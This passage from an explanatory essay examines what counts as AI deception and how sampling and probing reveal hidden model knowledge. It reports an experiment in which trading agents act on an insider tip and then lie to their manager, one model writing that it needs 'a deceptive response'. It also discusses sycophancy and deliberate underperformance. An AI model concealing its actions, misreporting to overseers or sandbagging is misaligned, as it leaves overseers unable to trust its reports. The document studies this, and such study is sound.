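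This gives the purpose view a good explanation of John, but if every aim belongs to a character, a model could run a successful fraud and its defenders could always say that it was only in character. Shanahan and his co-authors anticipated this problem, remarking that someone who had sent real money to a real bank account would take little comfort in learning that the agent responsible was playing a role. Unlike the novelist's detective, a chatbot's salesman can sell someone a car if the chatbot has access to email and a payment system.

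So the defence from fiction depends on who knows that it is fiction. Breitman knew he was playing a game. A customer who believes she is dealing with an ordinary assistant has not agreed to a story, and if the character's lines are chosen to get her money, the narrow sense seems to apply to the system.

### Intention, omission and silence

The narrow sense of deception comes from a philosophical tradition that James Edwin Mahon surveys in *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. He gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, an attempt to deceive counts as deception only if the victim ends up with the false belief.

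Deceiving therefore differs from lying in two ways. A liar has to state something, whereas a person can deceive without speaking, for example by leaving a packed suitcase in the hall to suggest a trip. Deceiving also requires that someone be convinced, while a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it.

If deception requires intention, honest mistakes and accidents do not count as deception. A man whose new haircut makes a neighbour mistake him for his brother has caused a false belief, but he has not deceived the neighbour. An ordinary recall failure is similar, because the model's output causes a false belief but nothing in the model aims at causing it.

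Unsaid knowledge raises a further problem, because silence is often innocent. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), mapped the possibilities. A deceiver can affect what someone believes in four ways:

- The victim acquires a false belief.
- The victim keeps a false belief that she already had.
- The victim loses a true belief.
- The victim goes on lacking a true belief.

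In each case the deceiver may either help bring the result about (deception by commission) or knowingly let it happen (deception by omission), which makes eight kinds in all.

Thomas Carson defines deception more narrowly in *Lying and Deception* (2010). For him, withholding information means failing to offer something that would help another person gain true beliefs or correct false ones. He does not generally count this as deception, and a person who merely stays ignorant has not been deceived. But silence can deceive when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to speak. In his example, a tax adviser knows of a legitimate exemption that would save her client a good deal of money but does not mention it. The client is entitled to assume that she would have told him, so he concludes from her silence that he has no further savings to claim.

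Carson also discusses true statements that mislead. In his example, a man selling a car that overheats is asked about the problem and replies that he once drove the car across the Mojave Desert on a very hot day without trouble. His reply is true, but the drive took place years ago.

An assistant that openly refuses to answer only withholds information. One that is asked "Is it safe to take these together?" and doesn't mention a danger is closer to the tax adviser, because the user will assume there isn't one. But the adviser knew about the exemption and chose not to mention it. If a model's internal states carry the warning but the model fails to retrieve it, the model omits the warning without choosing to.

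### A definition for AI agents

Intention is an awkward condition for software, so Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues tried to define it by behaviour. Their paper *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of how agents' decisions, facts about the world and payoffs affect one another. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if three things hold:

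1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Suppose S is a program selling a used car with a faulty engine, T is a buyer, and φ is "the engine is sound". If S says the engine is sound, T buys the car and S earns 10. If S admits the fault, T walks away and S earns nothing.

Ward and colleagues define belief by what an agent does. T believes φ if she acts as she would after observing that φ was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. T buys the car. She would also have bought it if a mechanic had shown her that the engine was sound, and would have refused if he had shown her the fault, so she believes that the engine is sound. The same test applies to S. If S would use the car for its own deliveries after observing that the engine was sound, but leaves it in the yard, S does not believe φ.

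Intention needs a comparison. Let U(a) be what S expects to earn from action a. In simplified form, S intends to cause the sale by doing a if some alternative b would be at least as good once the sale was guaranteed:

U(b, with the sale fixed) ≥ U(a).

S earns 10 by stating that the engine is sound. If T were certain to buy the car regardless of what S said, S would also earn 10 by admitting the fault. The false statement was worth making only because it produced the sale, so S intended the sale.

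In another version, S earns 1 for reading the line "the engine is sound" from a script, and nothing for sales. Holding the sale fixed does not make honesty any more attractive, because admitting the fault still earns 0 and reading the line still earns 1. T buys a faulty car in this version too, but S did not intend that, and T's false belief is a side effect.

Like the program that reads the script, GPT-3 did not deceive anyone in the case of John under this definition, because its training score never depended on what readers concluded about its abilities.

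On this view, the human simulator from the diamond vault does count as deceptive. If the reporter's payoff is the approval that trained it, then when the camera shows a fake diamond, answering "yes" wins approval and telling the truth does not. If approval were guaranteed either way, telling the truth would do just as well, so the reporter intends to win approval by answering "yes". The owners then falsely believe that the diamond is safe. By the behavioural test, the reporter does not believe this itself, because its answers follow what a person would conclude from the footage and never vary with where the diamond really is.

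All three conditions hold, even though the reporter does not believe that the diamond is gone. The reporter probably would not count as deceptive under Mahon's traditional definition, which requires the deceiver to believe that the claim it leads others to accept is false. Ward and colleagues, like Carson, require only that the deceiver not believe the claim. A reporter that is indifferent to the truth can then deceive, provided that it benefits from the false belief.

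This brings the narrow sense close to the functional account of deception in Chen and colleagues' survey, which requires the sender to benefit. But the result depends on treating the training score as the reporter's own payoff. A trained network contains no list of payoffs like the one a game's designer writes down, so someone has to infer what, if anything, the network pursues.

### Behavioural and strategic deception

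Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, partly agree with both sides of the dispute. They define deception broadly, then arrange cases by how far a goal explains them. In their example, a model falsely tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." This could happen in three ways. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the user's false belief would serve, such as keeping her engaged.

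They call deception behavioural when it is a side effect of training and nothing indicates that the model chose the output to advance an objective. They call it strategic only when there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would advance it, and selects misleading outputs for that reason.

Requiring that the model represent people as misled is stricter than anything in Ward and colleagues' definition. Christiano doesn't describe the human simulator as representing the owners as misled, so it would count as strategic only if researchers found such a representation. Two accounts that both require a purpose can therefore lead to different conclusions about the most important example in the dispute.

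Apart from goals, Shi and colleagues classify deception by mechanism. Fabrication produces false content. Omission leaves out relevant information, such as a caveat or the model's uncertainty. Pragmatic distortion misleads with true statements, through framing or selective emphasis, as Carson's car seller did. They also record what the deception is about, from facts in the world to the model's abilities, and whether its audience is a developer, an evaluator or a user. They list two subjects, future commitments and stated objectives, only under strategic deception, because a system needs goals before it can misrepresent them.

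The scheme reveals a gap in testing for unsaid knowledge. All 50 benchmarks in the review test fabrication, but only 18 percent test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion without making it their main subject. Omission is harder to test because the designer has to specify what the model should have told the user.

The taxonomy uses the word "deception" broadly. In one respect it is broader than the view that leaving knowledge unsaid is dishonest, because it includes a model that invents a citation when it has no latent knowledge to leave out. Yet most of the practical consequences depend on the narrow view's distinction between deception with and without a purpose. Shi and colleagues expect better training signals to correct behavioural deception, while strategic deception calls for limits on a system's objectives and on what it knows about its situation. They also expect the risks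 of strategic deception to grow with the model's capabilities.

They treat the distinction as a spectrum and apply it to the best explanation of an output rather than the output itself. A weak representation of a goal might influence an answer without amounting to a plan. This makes the disagreement about John one that evidence could in principle settle, though it doesn't resolve the disagreement about the word.

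### An insider tip left out of a report

Some experiments produce cases that look deceptive in either sense. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), Onyame, Zhou and colleagues used a simulated trading firm that Scheurer and colleagues designed in 2023. An AI agent manages the firm's portfolio. It sees a public recommendation to hold a stock and receives a confidential tip that a merger is about to be announced. The agent decides whether to trade, reports the basis of its decision to a manager, and then answers a direct question about whether it knew about the merger in advance. No prompt tells it to use the tip or to hide it.

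The researchers tested seven open-weight models, running each combination of model, instructions, pressure and team structure 100 times. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4 percent of runs and kept up the deception under questioning in 31.0 percent. Teams of three agents, which divided information gathering, planning and deciding among themselves, traded on the tip in 68.2 percent of runs and kept up the deception in 62.2 percent.

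These figures imply that a single agent that made the trade kept up a false account about 88 percent of the time, and a team that made it did so about 91 percent of the time. Working in a team mostly made the improper trade more common and had little effect on how often agents concealed it afterwards.

The deception rate counts both reports that misrepresent the role of the tip and reports that leave it out, so it does not measure omission alone. In a case of pure omission, an agent could list three true, public reasons for buying the stock and not mention the tip. Because the report is supposed to give the basis of the trade, the manager would conclude that these were the agent's reasons. The case is like Carson's example of the tax adviser, except that the agent's duty to disclose is even plainer.

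Onyame and colleagues also print the reasoning that one model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote before it answered the manager's question. The model wrote that the trade rested on inside information, concluded "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response", and decided to present the trade as fortunate timing. It then told the manager that the trade was based on market trends and technical indicators. Taken at face value, this meets every condition in the taxonomy: the model has an aim, represents that a false belief would serve it, and chooses its answer for that reason.

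Written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produces an answer, so there is reason not to take it at face value. The transcript also resembles familiar stories in which a trader breaks the rules and covers it up, so a good text predictor might write the cover-up without any further aim. Instructions to be ruthless cannot fully explain the deception, though. In one comparison, teams whose instructions stressed ethical conduct still kept up the deception in 80 percent of runs when the firm's survival was threatened.

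Further training on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, cut the teams' rate of improper trades from 68 to 37 percent and their rate of deceptive reports from 62 to 32 percent. Most of the drop in deceptive reports came from agents that no longer had an improper trade to hide. Deceptive reports still followed about 86 percent of the improper trades, compared with about 91 percent before the training.

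### Four cases under both senses

The two senses of deception give different verdicts on the same behaviour, and sometimes neither verdict is possible until someone supplies a missing fact.

| Case | Broad sense: systematically causing false beliefs | Narrow sense: causing or keeping up a false belief as a means to an end |
|---|---|---|
| A model cannot recall a fact and gives a wrong answer | Yes, if it gives the wrong answer regularly and users believe it. No, if it tells them that it is unsure. | No. The false belief serves nothing. |
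| A model writes a character who does not know the answer | No, if readers know that it is fiction. Yes, if they regularly take the character's ignorance for the model's. | No, unless the system writes the character in order to make people underestimate it. |
| A model bends its answer to please the user | Yes, if users regularly come away with false beliefs. | Disputed. Yes for Ward and colleagues, if approval is the model's payoff. For Shi and colleagues, only if the model represents that misleading the user brings approval. |
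| An agent leaves an insider tip out of its report | Yes, if such reports regularly make managers think that the trade rested on public information. | Yes, if it left the tip out to hide the reason for the trade. No, if it lost track of the tip. |

The recall failure shows why the narrow sense of deception, which requires a purpose, is attractive: it distinguishes a forgetful system from a scheming one. The insider tip shows that this sense can cover silence as well as false statements. Answers bent to please the user are hard to classify, and they are much more common in everyday use than simulated insider trading.

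### Whether the narrow sense excuses too much

If deception needs a purpose and nobody can establish a network's purposes, a developer can answer any complaint of deception by saying that nobody has shown a purpose. The same difficulty motivated Yudkowsky's bounty.

One of his critics, who had tried many prompts in AI Dungeon, thought that he had set an unfair standard. The critic compared the bounty to demanding definitive proof that God had not burned an image of the Virgin Mary into a slice of toast. When a simple explanation fits the evidence, the person who proposes a hidden intention should have to support it. That is fair in John's case, because a poor grasp of brackets explains his errors well enough. It is less persuasive for a system that manages money and can plan, because wrongly concluding that such a system is not deceptive would do much more harm.

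Defenders of the narrow sense can also reply that we never see people's purposes directly either. A jury infers a trader's intention from what he stood to gain, what he knew, and how his story changed when someone questioned him. Researchers can look for similar evidence about a model. They can vary what it gains from someone's false belief and see whether its answers change accordingly, compare its stated intentions with its later actions, read its reasoning, or examine its internal states.

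Changing the incentive can identify a forgetful model, but it is much worse at separating a trained habit of agreement from a plan to win approval, because both produce more flattery when flattery is rewarded. Shi and colleagues say that the observable behaviour in the two cases is identical. Researchers need evidence from inside the model to tell them apart, and someone who insists on the strict reading of "purpose" will often have to leave the question open.

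Leaving open whether the model deceived the user need not mean excusing it. A regulator who reads "no purpose shown" as "no deception" is mistaken, because the phrase describes only the evidence and the definition does not equate the two. The user may still have a complaint of negligence even if deception is not established.

The purpose may also lie outside the model. Suppose a company learns that its raters reward pleasant falsehoods, and it keeps training on their ratings because customers stay longer. The chatbot may only have a habit of agreeing, but the company knows that the customers' false beliefs serve its own ends. The company has therefore deceived its customers, even in the narrow sense.

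## What sampling can and cannot show about knowledge

Anyone who accuses a chatbot of deceiving by omission, in either the broad or the narrow sense, first has to show that it knew what it left out. The easiest way is to ask again, with the same prompt or a new one, and see whether the missing answer appears.

### Branwen's principle

On 17 July 2020, Gwern Branwen reminded GPT-3 users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He wrote that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, and he concluded that the failure had been his own.

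Branwen compared testing GPT-3 to giving a child an IQ test. A child may do badly because she is bored, afraid of the psychologist or not fluent in the language, but she can hardly get a top score by accident. A low score from a session that went wrong is therefore weak evidence about her ability. He argued that one failed prompt is likewise weak evidence about GPT-3's ability, and that testers should ask whether any prompt works. He expected people who reported a failure to have tried several approaches, checked their sampling settings and looked at where the answers went wrong.

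Two early cases supported him. In OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts later raised its score above 70 percent. Marcus and Davis used AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay tried the questions AI Dungeon had failed on GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them.

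Branwen's slogan makes one claim about failures and another about successes. Some arithmetic shows how far each of them holds.

### What a thousand failures rule out

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability p each time someone asks. The chance that k independent samples include at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

the formula with which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains why scores rise with repeated attempts. If p is 0.001, the chance that 1,000 samples all miss is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. A tester who draws 1,000 answers to each question, as Gekhman and colleagues did in 2025, will therefore overlook more than a third of the answers that a model gives once in a thousand tries. It takes about 3,000 samples to bring that share down to 5 percent.

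The same formula gives a 95 percent upper bound on the model's success rate. After 1,000 misses, the tester solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 to find the success rate p at which such a run of failures would have only a 5 percent chance. The answer is about 0.003.

That bound applies only to the prompt and settings the tester used. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each a single token, and the right one has probability 0.001 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, a common choice in such experiments, its probability falls to about 0.00001, and 1,000 samples will miss it 99 percent of the time. Many testers also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up some share of the probability, often 95 percent. At 95 percent, the model can never produce the right answer. A different prompt, though, might make it the most probable answer.

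More samples cannot make up for a prompt that blocks the answer. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a model knows a fact and that it doesn't. If it knows the fact, there is an 80 percent chance that our prompt suits it, and then it gives the fact in 1 percent of samples. There is a 20 percent chance that the prompt blocks the fact entirely. A model that doesn't know the fact never produces it. After n failures, Bayes' rule gives

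P(knows) = (0.8 × 0.99^n + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.99^n + 1.2).

This is 33 percent after 100 failures and 17 percent after 500. It never drops below one sixth (0.2/1.2), however many samples fail.

A second kind of elicitation can lower that floor. Suppose further training would reliably bring out the fact in three quarters of the cases where the prompt blocks it. If the training also fails, the floor falls from one sixth to just under 5 percent. These figures are invented, and a tester who thinks blocked knowledge is rare will start with a lower floor. But she cannot learn how often a prompt blocks what a model knows just by repeating that prompt. Deliberate underperformance makes failure even weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

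### When a correct answer is a guess

Branwen's word "prove" also overstates what correct answers show. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include at least one correct answer 94 percent of the time. Even if a model that knew the answer were certain to give it at least once in ten tries, seeing it do so would multiply the odds that it knows by only 1.06. The number of correct answers is more useful, since a guesser gets six or more out of ten only about 2 percent of the time.

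Open-ended questions make guessing harder, but the chance of a lucky answer is seldom zero. "What is six plus eight?" has infinitely many wrong answers, but a model that could not add would probably still answer with a small number. If it picked at random from 1 to 20, it would give 14 at least once in three tries about one time in seven. The baseline is therefore how often a model without the knowledge would produce the right answer, which depends on what such a model tends to write as well as on the number of options. For a long program that passes a demanding set of tests, the baseline is close to zero, so a single success is good evidence of knowledge.

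Researchers now design their tests to limit correct answers reached by luck. *INFUSER* (2026), which introduces a training method, excludes purely multiple-choice tests from its study of repeated sampling because guessing would inflate the scores. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 samples per question, arguing that larger numbers give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

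### GPT-3 and the bonks in a quoit

Even when a model clearly performs better than chance, it can be hard to say which piece of knowledge its success demonstrates. GPT-3's answers about how many eyes the sun and a blade of grass have came from Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. Lacker also asked how many bonks are in a quoit, and GPT-3 answered three. He used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, with five ordinary questions as examples.

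Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, added an introduction to that prompt. It described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and it included two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected the question about the quoit. Arram Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports that GPT-3 gave a probability of 36 percent to the first token of "yo be real" and 17.5 percent to the first token of an ordinary answer. When Sabeti supplied the first token of the ordinary answer, GPT-3 wrote that a quoit has two bonks.

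Sabeti added more examples to the prompt and ran a larger test at temperature 0. GPT-3 identified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The nonsense question it missed asked for the volume of a square, which people get wrong too. Branwen's principle would predict this improvement under a new prompt.

However, GPT-3 dismissed some sensible questions as nonsense, including "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that every example beginning with "How" had been a nonsense question, and when he added two sensible ones, the error went away. GPT-3 also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", he thought because it was too close to a nonsense example about rainbows and Hawaii. To some extent, then, GPT-3 was comparing the wording of new questions with that of the examples.

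Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and that whether a question made sense mattered little. Sabeti's nonsense questions were all unusual, so GPT-3 could have been responding to either trait. The two explanations predict different responses to questions that make sense but that hardly anyone asks, so Davis wrote some. He also let GPT-3 reply "I don't know" to meaningful questions it couldn't answer.

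When Davis asked GPT-3 whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, it replied "yo be real". It gave the same reply when he asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Of the questions it answered, it got five right and two wrong. Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to sort the questions better than chance on a very small sample, but was certainly not reliable.

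His explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. In Sabeti's test, GPT-3 treated all the questions about physical impossibilities as sensible. It answered yes when asked whether a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox, which can't be a common question. The successes do show that GPT-3 had information that separates most nonsense from most ordinary questions. Deciding whether to call this knowledge of what makes sense requires tests like Davis's, which use questions for which the rival explanations predict different answers.

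### Whether rare successes show ability

A larger dispute of the same kind began in 2025 over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method companies use to train models to solve math and programming problems. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The trained model scores higher, but this could be because it has learned something new or because it now does more reliably what it could already do. If the second explanation is right, the model had considerable ability before this training that its ordinary answers did not show.

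In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of samples rose into the tens and hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and that training made those solutions more frequent but lost some others.

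Many researchers treat pass@k as evidence of latent ability. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), for example, takes at least one success in eight samples to show an ability that a single attempt would miss.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, objected that a large k rewards guessing. If a model has any chance of producing the right answer, pass@k approaches 100 percent as k grows. They tested this on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. An untrained model solved every problem when given 8,192 samples for each. A program that picked at random among the 30 values would have a 97 percent chance of hitting a given answer within 100 tries.

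Cover@τ is the share of problems for which at least a proportion τ of a model's samples are correct. Suppose model A answers each problem correctly in half of its samples, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one sample per problem, both score 50 percent on average, but their Cover@τ scores differ. At τ = 0.2, A scores 100 percent and B scores 50 percent. At τ = 0.8, A scores zero and B still scores 50 percent.

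Dragoi and colleagues also proved that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ,

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

For k = 1, the weights are equal. For k = 100, more than 99 percent of the weight falls on success rates below 5 percent, so the score depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds. Under the new measure, the untrained models looked much weaker. On average across five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from those used in training, the untrained model reached a 20 percent success rate on 15 percent of problems and an 80 percent success rate on 1 percent. The best trained model reached those rates on 34 percent and 23 percent of problems.

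This objection is right about problems with few possible answers. But Cover@τ measures reliability, so it can't show that rare successes are generally luck. A model that writes a valid proof once in 200 attempts has not guessed it. Yue and colleagues had foreseen the problem, so they tested programming tasks, where a solution must pass a full set of tests, and read the reasoning behind some of the mathematical answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the untrained model solved 25 questions in fewer than 5 percent of its samples. For 24 of these, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning.

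The check matters more for AIME, a harder competition, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64 percent of the time. On AIME questions that the untrained model rarely solved, Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning for five of six, excluding a seventh that they could not classify. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the rare successes were not lucky guesses.

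It is less clear that the trained models had lost anything. According to Dragoi and colleagues, Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that this apparent loss is an artefact of pass@k, and proposed counting a success only when both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. In *INFUSER*, a trained version of Qwen3-8B stayed ahead of the untrained one at every k up to 128 on four mathematics benchmarks, but the two curves crossed at k = 4 on a general reasoning benchmark. So the crossing depends on the training method and the subject. Neither result casts doubt on the valid solutions that Yue and colleagues found in untrained models.

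Those solutions still give a user little reason to say that an untrained model kept something from her. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge to their training data, notes that pass@k ignores how a model's probability is spread over its responses. With k = 8, a model that is right once in eight samples gets the same score as one that is right every time. If a model writes one correct solution in 500, someone with an answer key can find it, but nothing yet suggests that the model could have picked it out. OpenAI's test for misalignment, which it applied to Codex, requires that the model be *capable* of the better output. If one success in 500 were enough to meet that condition, the condition would rule out hardly any failures as misalignment.

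People also use pass@k to argue that a problem is beyond a model. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) treats consistent failure across a vast number of samples as a sign of this. That may be a reasonable guess, but the samples usually share one prompt. Yue and colleagues gave their untrained models no worked examples, to keep the comparison fair, although researchers commonly use such examples to guide these models. With a better prompt, the models might well have been able to solve some of the problems they never solved.

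### Elicitation beyond the prompt

The pseudonymous blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) argues that even careful prompting is a poor test of ability and greatly underestimates what language models can do. An experimenter testing whether a mouse can learn a maze puts food at the end to give the mouse a reason to reach it. Prompting gives a text predictor no comparable reason to show its ability, since a good continuation may require a mistake.

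The recommended method, which nost calls ecological evaluation, is to train the model further on the task or attach a small trainable component to it. Either gives the model a direct signal about what the tester wants. In OpenAI's comparison, BERT-Large did about as well as GPT-3 on most tasks, despite being 500 times smaller. BERT-Large had received further training on each task, usually with more examples than GPT-3 got in its prompt, so the comparison was uneven. Still, nost thought that either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts had brought out, or its extra size had added very little.

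Further training may teach the ability it is supposed to reveal. According to the post, however, adjusting only the bias terms, a small part of a model's weights, brings much the same benefit as adjusting all of them. Such a slight change seems more likely to strengthen patterns the model could already recognize than to create new ones. This argument is fair for simple tasks like classifying sentences, but less convincing for a task that needs a long chain of new steps. To guard against teaching the ability, a tester can train the model on one set of facts and ask it about another.

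The gap between what a model can do and what a particular test brings out is now often called the elicitation gap. To look for its effects in academic research, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models. Some models have a reasoning mode, which lets them write out their thinking before they answer. Only 21 percent of the full-text articles on such models disclosed whether that mode was on. Yet they estimate that about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general. A claim that AI cannot diagnose a disease may therefore rest on a test of one small model that answered without reasoning or tools.

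Two organisations that test AI systems had described this gap earlier, as Gringras and Salahshoor recount. Apollo Research observed that models which fail a bare prompt often succeed once they have tools and a program to organize their work. METR found that, on some tasks involving a series of actions, how the model was elicited mattered much more than which version was used. Small handicaps can also add up. If nine aspects of a test each independently cut performance by a tenth, only 39 percent remains. Gringras and Salahshoor present that figure as an illustration and acknowledge that the effects interact in practice. Since they did not repeat any of the experiments, they can't say how many reported failures would disappear under better conditions.

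The same reasoning applies when developers try to delete a fact from a model. Suppose a model has learned a private person's phone number, and its developer trains it until the probability of the number falls from 90 percent to 1 percent. At temperature 0 the number never appears, so a tester using that setting will report that it is gone. Someone who draws 300 samples at temperature 1 has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Random guessing would almost never produce a particular ten-digit number in 300 tries, so one appearance shows that the model kept the number, provided the prompt did not contain it.

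If the 300 samples don't include the number, it may still be in the weights. A stronger test is to take a set of unrelated facts that the developer has tried to delete, train the model again on half of them, and ask about the other half. If the model can then state facts from the second half, it must have kept them, because the new training data did not contain them.

### Whether anything could refute a claim of hidden ability

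If a defender can blame every failure on the prompt, it may seem that no evidence could count against a model's ability. Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be disprovable by observation. *The Refutability Gap* applies his standard to recent reports that language models derive new science or match human intelligence, and concludes that those reports fail it. People could make the same complaint about Branwen's principle, though the paper isn't aimed at it.

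"Some prompt would get GPT-3 to do this" is a claim that something exists, and such claims are hard to disprove. *Falsificationism is false* gives the textbook example of life somewhere in an infinite universe. Finding life on one other planet would prove the claim, but no search could rule it out. The complaint is therefore correct about the claim that a working prompt exists. Branwen's principle, however, is about what successes and failures can establish. It does not imply that GPT-3 has any particular ability, and it gives no reason to believe in an ability that has never shown up.

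Without further conditions, the claim is also too easy to prove, because a prompt that contains the answer and asks the model to repeat it will always work. The prompt therefore mustn't supply the knowledge being tested, which is hard to ensure. Someone who knows the answer and rewrites a prompt forty times, keeping whatever helps, may put some of her own knowledge into it. *The Refutability Gap* makes a similar criticism of researchers who leave out the record of their exchanges with a model, since readers then can't tell where a discovery came from. In nost's view, a tester who has refined a prompt in this way is evaluating a person and a machine together.

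A claim with stated limits avoids both problems. For example, someone might predict that a model will beat chance on a list of new questions, given twenty prompts written in advance, 500 samples for each, and an hour of further training on other questions. If it doesn't, the prediction was wrong, and it is less likely that the model has the ability at all. How much less likely depends on how often those methods would bring out the ability in a model that had it.

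### Evidence that the knowledge is missing

Branwen himself sometimes concluded that GPT-3 lacked an ability, and he based this on more than a run of bad answers. One example is the parity task, discussed in *how well can the gpt architecture solve the parity task*, a question on the forum LessWrong. The task is to report whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s. Branwen gave GPT-3 solved examples followed by a new string, with spaces between the digits so that each would be a separate token. GPT-3 mostly copied the previous line.

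He then looked at the probabilities. GPT-3 gave 0 and 1 almost exactly 50 percent each, and more examples made no difference. This is better evidence than a list of wrong answers, since a model with no knowledge of parity will be right half the time anyway. If GPT-3 had given the correct digit 51 percent, telling this apart from an even split would have taken around 10,000 samples, while the probabilities would have shown it immediately.

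Even flat probabilities are evidence about only one way of asking. They also hide partial success on this task, because changing any one digit changes the answer. A model that kept track of nine digits out of ten would also be at 50 percent. Branwen thought that GPT-3 might manage if it wrote out the steps, and another user objected that it could follow the written procedure almost perfectly and still slip occasionally.

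Something similar happened in 2022 with PaLM, Google's language model, on a puzzle called Web of Lies. For example, Ann tells the truth, Ben says that Ann lies, and Cleo says that Ben lies. Does Cleo tell the truth? This is a parity problem in words, because the answer depends on whether "lies" occurs an even or an odd number of times. With the standard prompt, PaLM scored about 50 percent at every size. With a prompt that demonstrated step-by-step reasoning, the largest version scored close to 100 percent.

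Theorists have shown that the usual training methods cannot learn a close relative of the parity task from questions and final answers alone in any practical number of training steps. Supplying the intermediate steps of the solution makes learning feasible. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) examines which transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and PaLM, can compute parity at all. Some can, so the limit isn't absolute. These findings and the flat probabilities make it likely that GPT-3 did not have the answer when it had to reply immediately, but they are no reason to think that it couldn't reach the answer by writing out the steps.

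Branwen also relied on a known cause when he replied to Demski about puns. He had already experimented with Tom Swifties, jokes in which an adverb puns on what Tom says, such as "shadily" for a man who got a great deal on his sunglasses. For the new test, he wrote a prompt with several jokes and good explanations of them to make the task clear. GPT-3's explanations of other jokes were mostly hopeless. In one joke, a vulture tries to board a plane with two dead raccoons and is told that the limit is one carrion bag. GPT-3's explanation said that "carrion" means dead animals but missed "carry-on". Its explanation of the old riddle about the door that is ajar came close, because it mentioned that a jar is a container, but that riddle may have appeared many times in its training text.

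Branwen thought GPT-3 probably failed to explain puns because it receives text as numbered tokens. The number for "carrion" doesn't indicate how the word sounds or that it resembles "carry-on". GPT-3 would have to learn such facts indirectly, from rhymes or from writing about pronunciation. That is difficult but possible, so the encoding doesn't prove that GPT-3 couldn't understand puns. But it gives a reason to expect the same failure under other prompts, which bad explanations alone could not do. Branwen concluded that GPT-3 simply didn't understand puns and so couldn't explain them, "honestly or not". If he was right, Demski's example of a model that knows what makes a pun funny and deliberately fails to explain it did not describe GPT-3.

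## Whether models hold facts that their answers leave out

A tester sees only what the model produces under her prompt, however many samples she draws. Someone with access to the model's internal states can also supply the right answer herself, along with some wrong ones, and check whether she can use those states to distinguish the right answer from the others. If she can, the model may hold a fact that no user would have found by asking again.

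### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. They start with a question, a list of plausible answers, and a scoring method that uses information from the model to give each answer a number. They then pair every correct answer on the list with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge, according to that scoring method, is

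K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. If K is 1, the model knows the fact perfectly by that method. The definition allows for several correct wordings, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and it does not depend on which answer a particular draw produced.

A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use the internal states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin. Nobody can test every external method, so the researchers tested three:

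- the probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), for which they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability of the option "correct"

The researchers put about 1,700 questions to each of three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. These answers are hard to guess, unlike capital cities, of which there are only about 200. For each question, the researchers collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and another language model marked them right or wrong. If the reference answer was not among them, the researchers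 added it.

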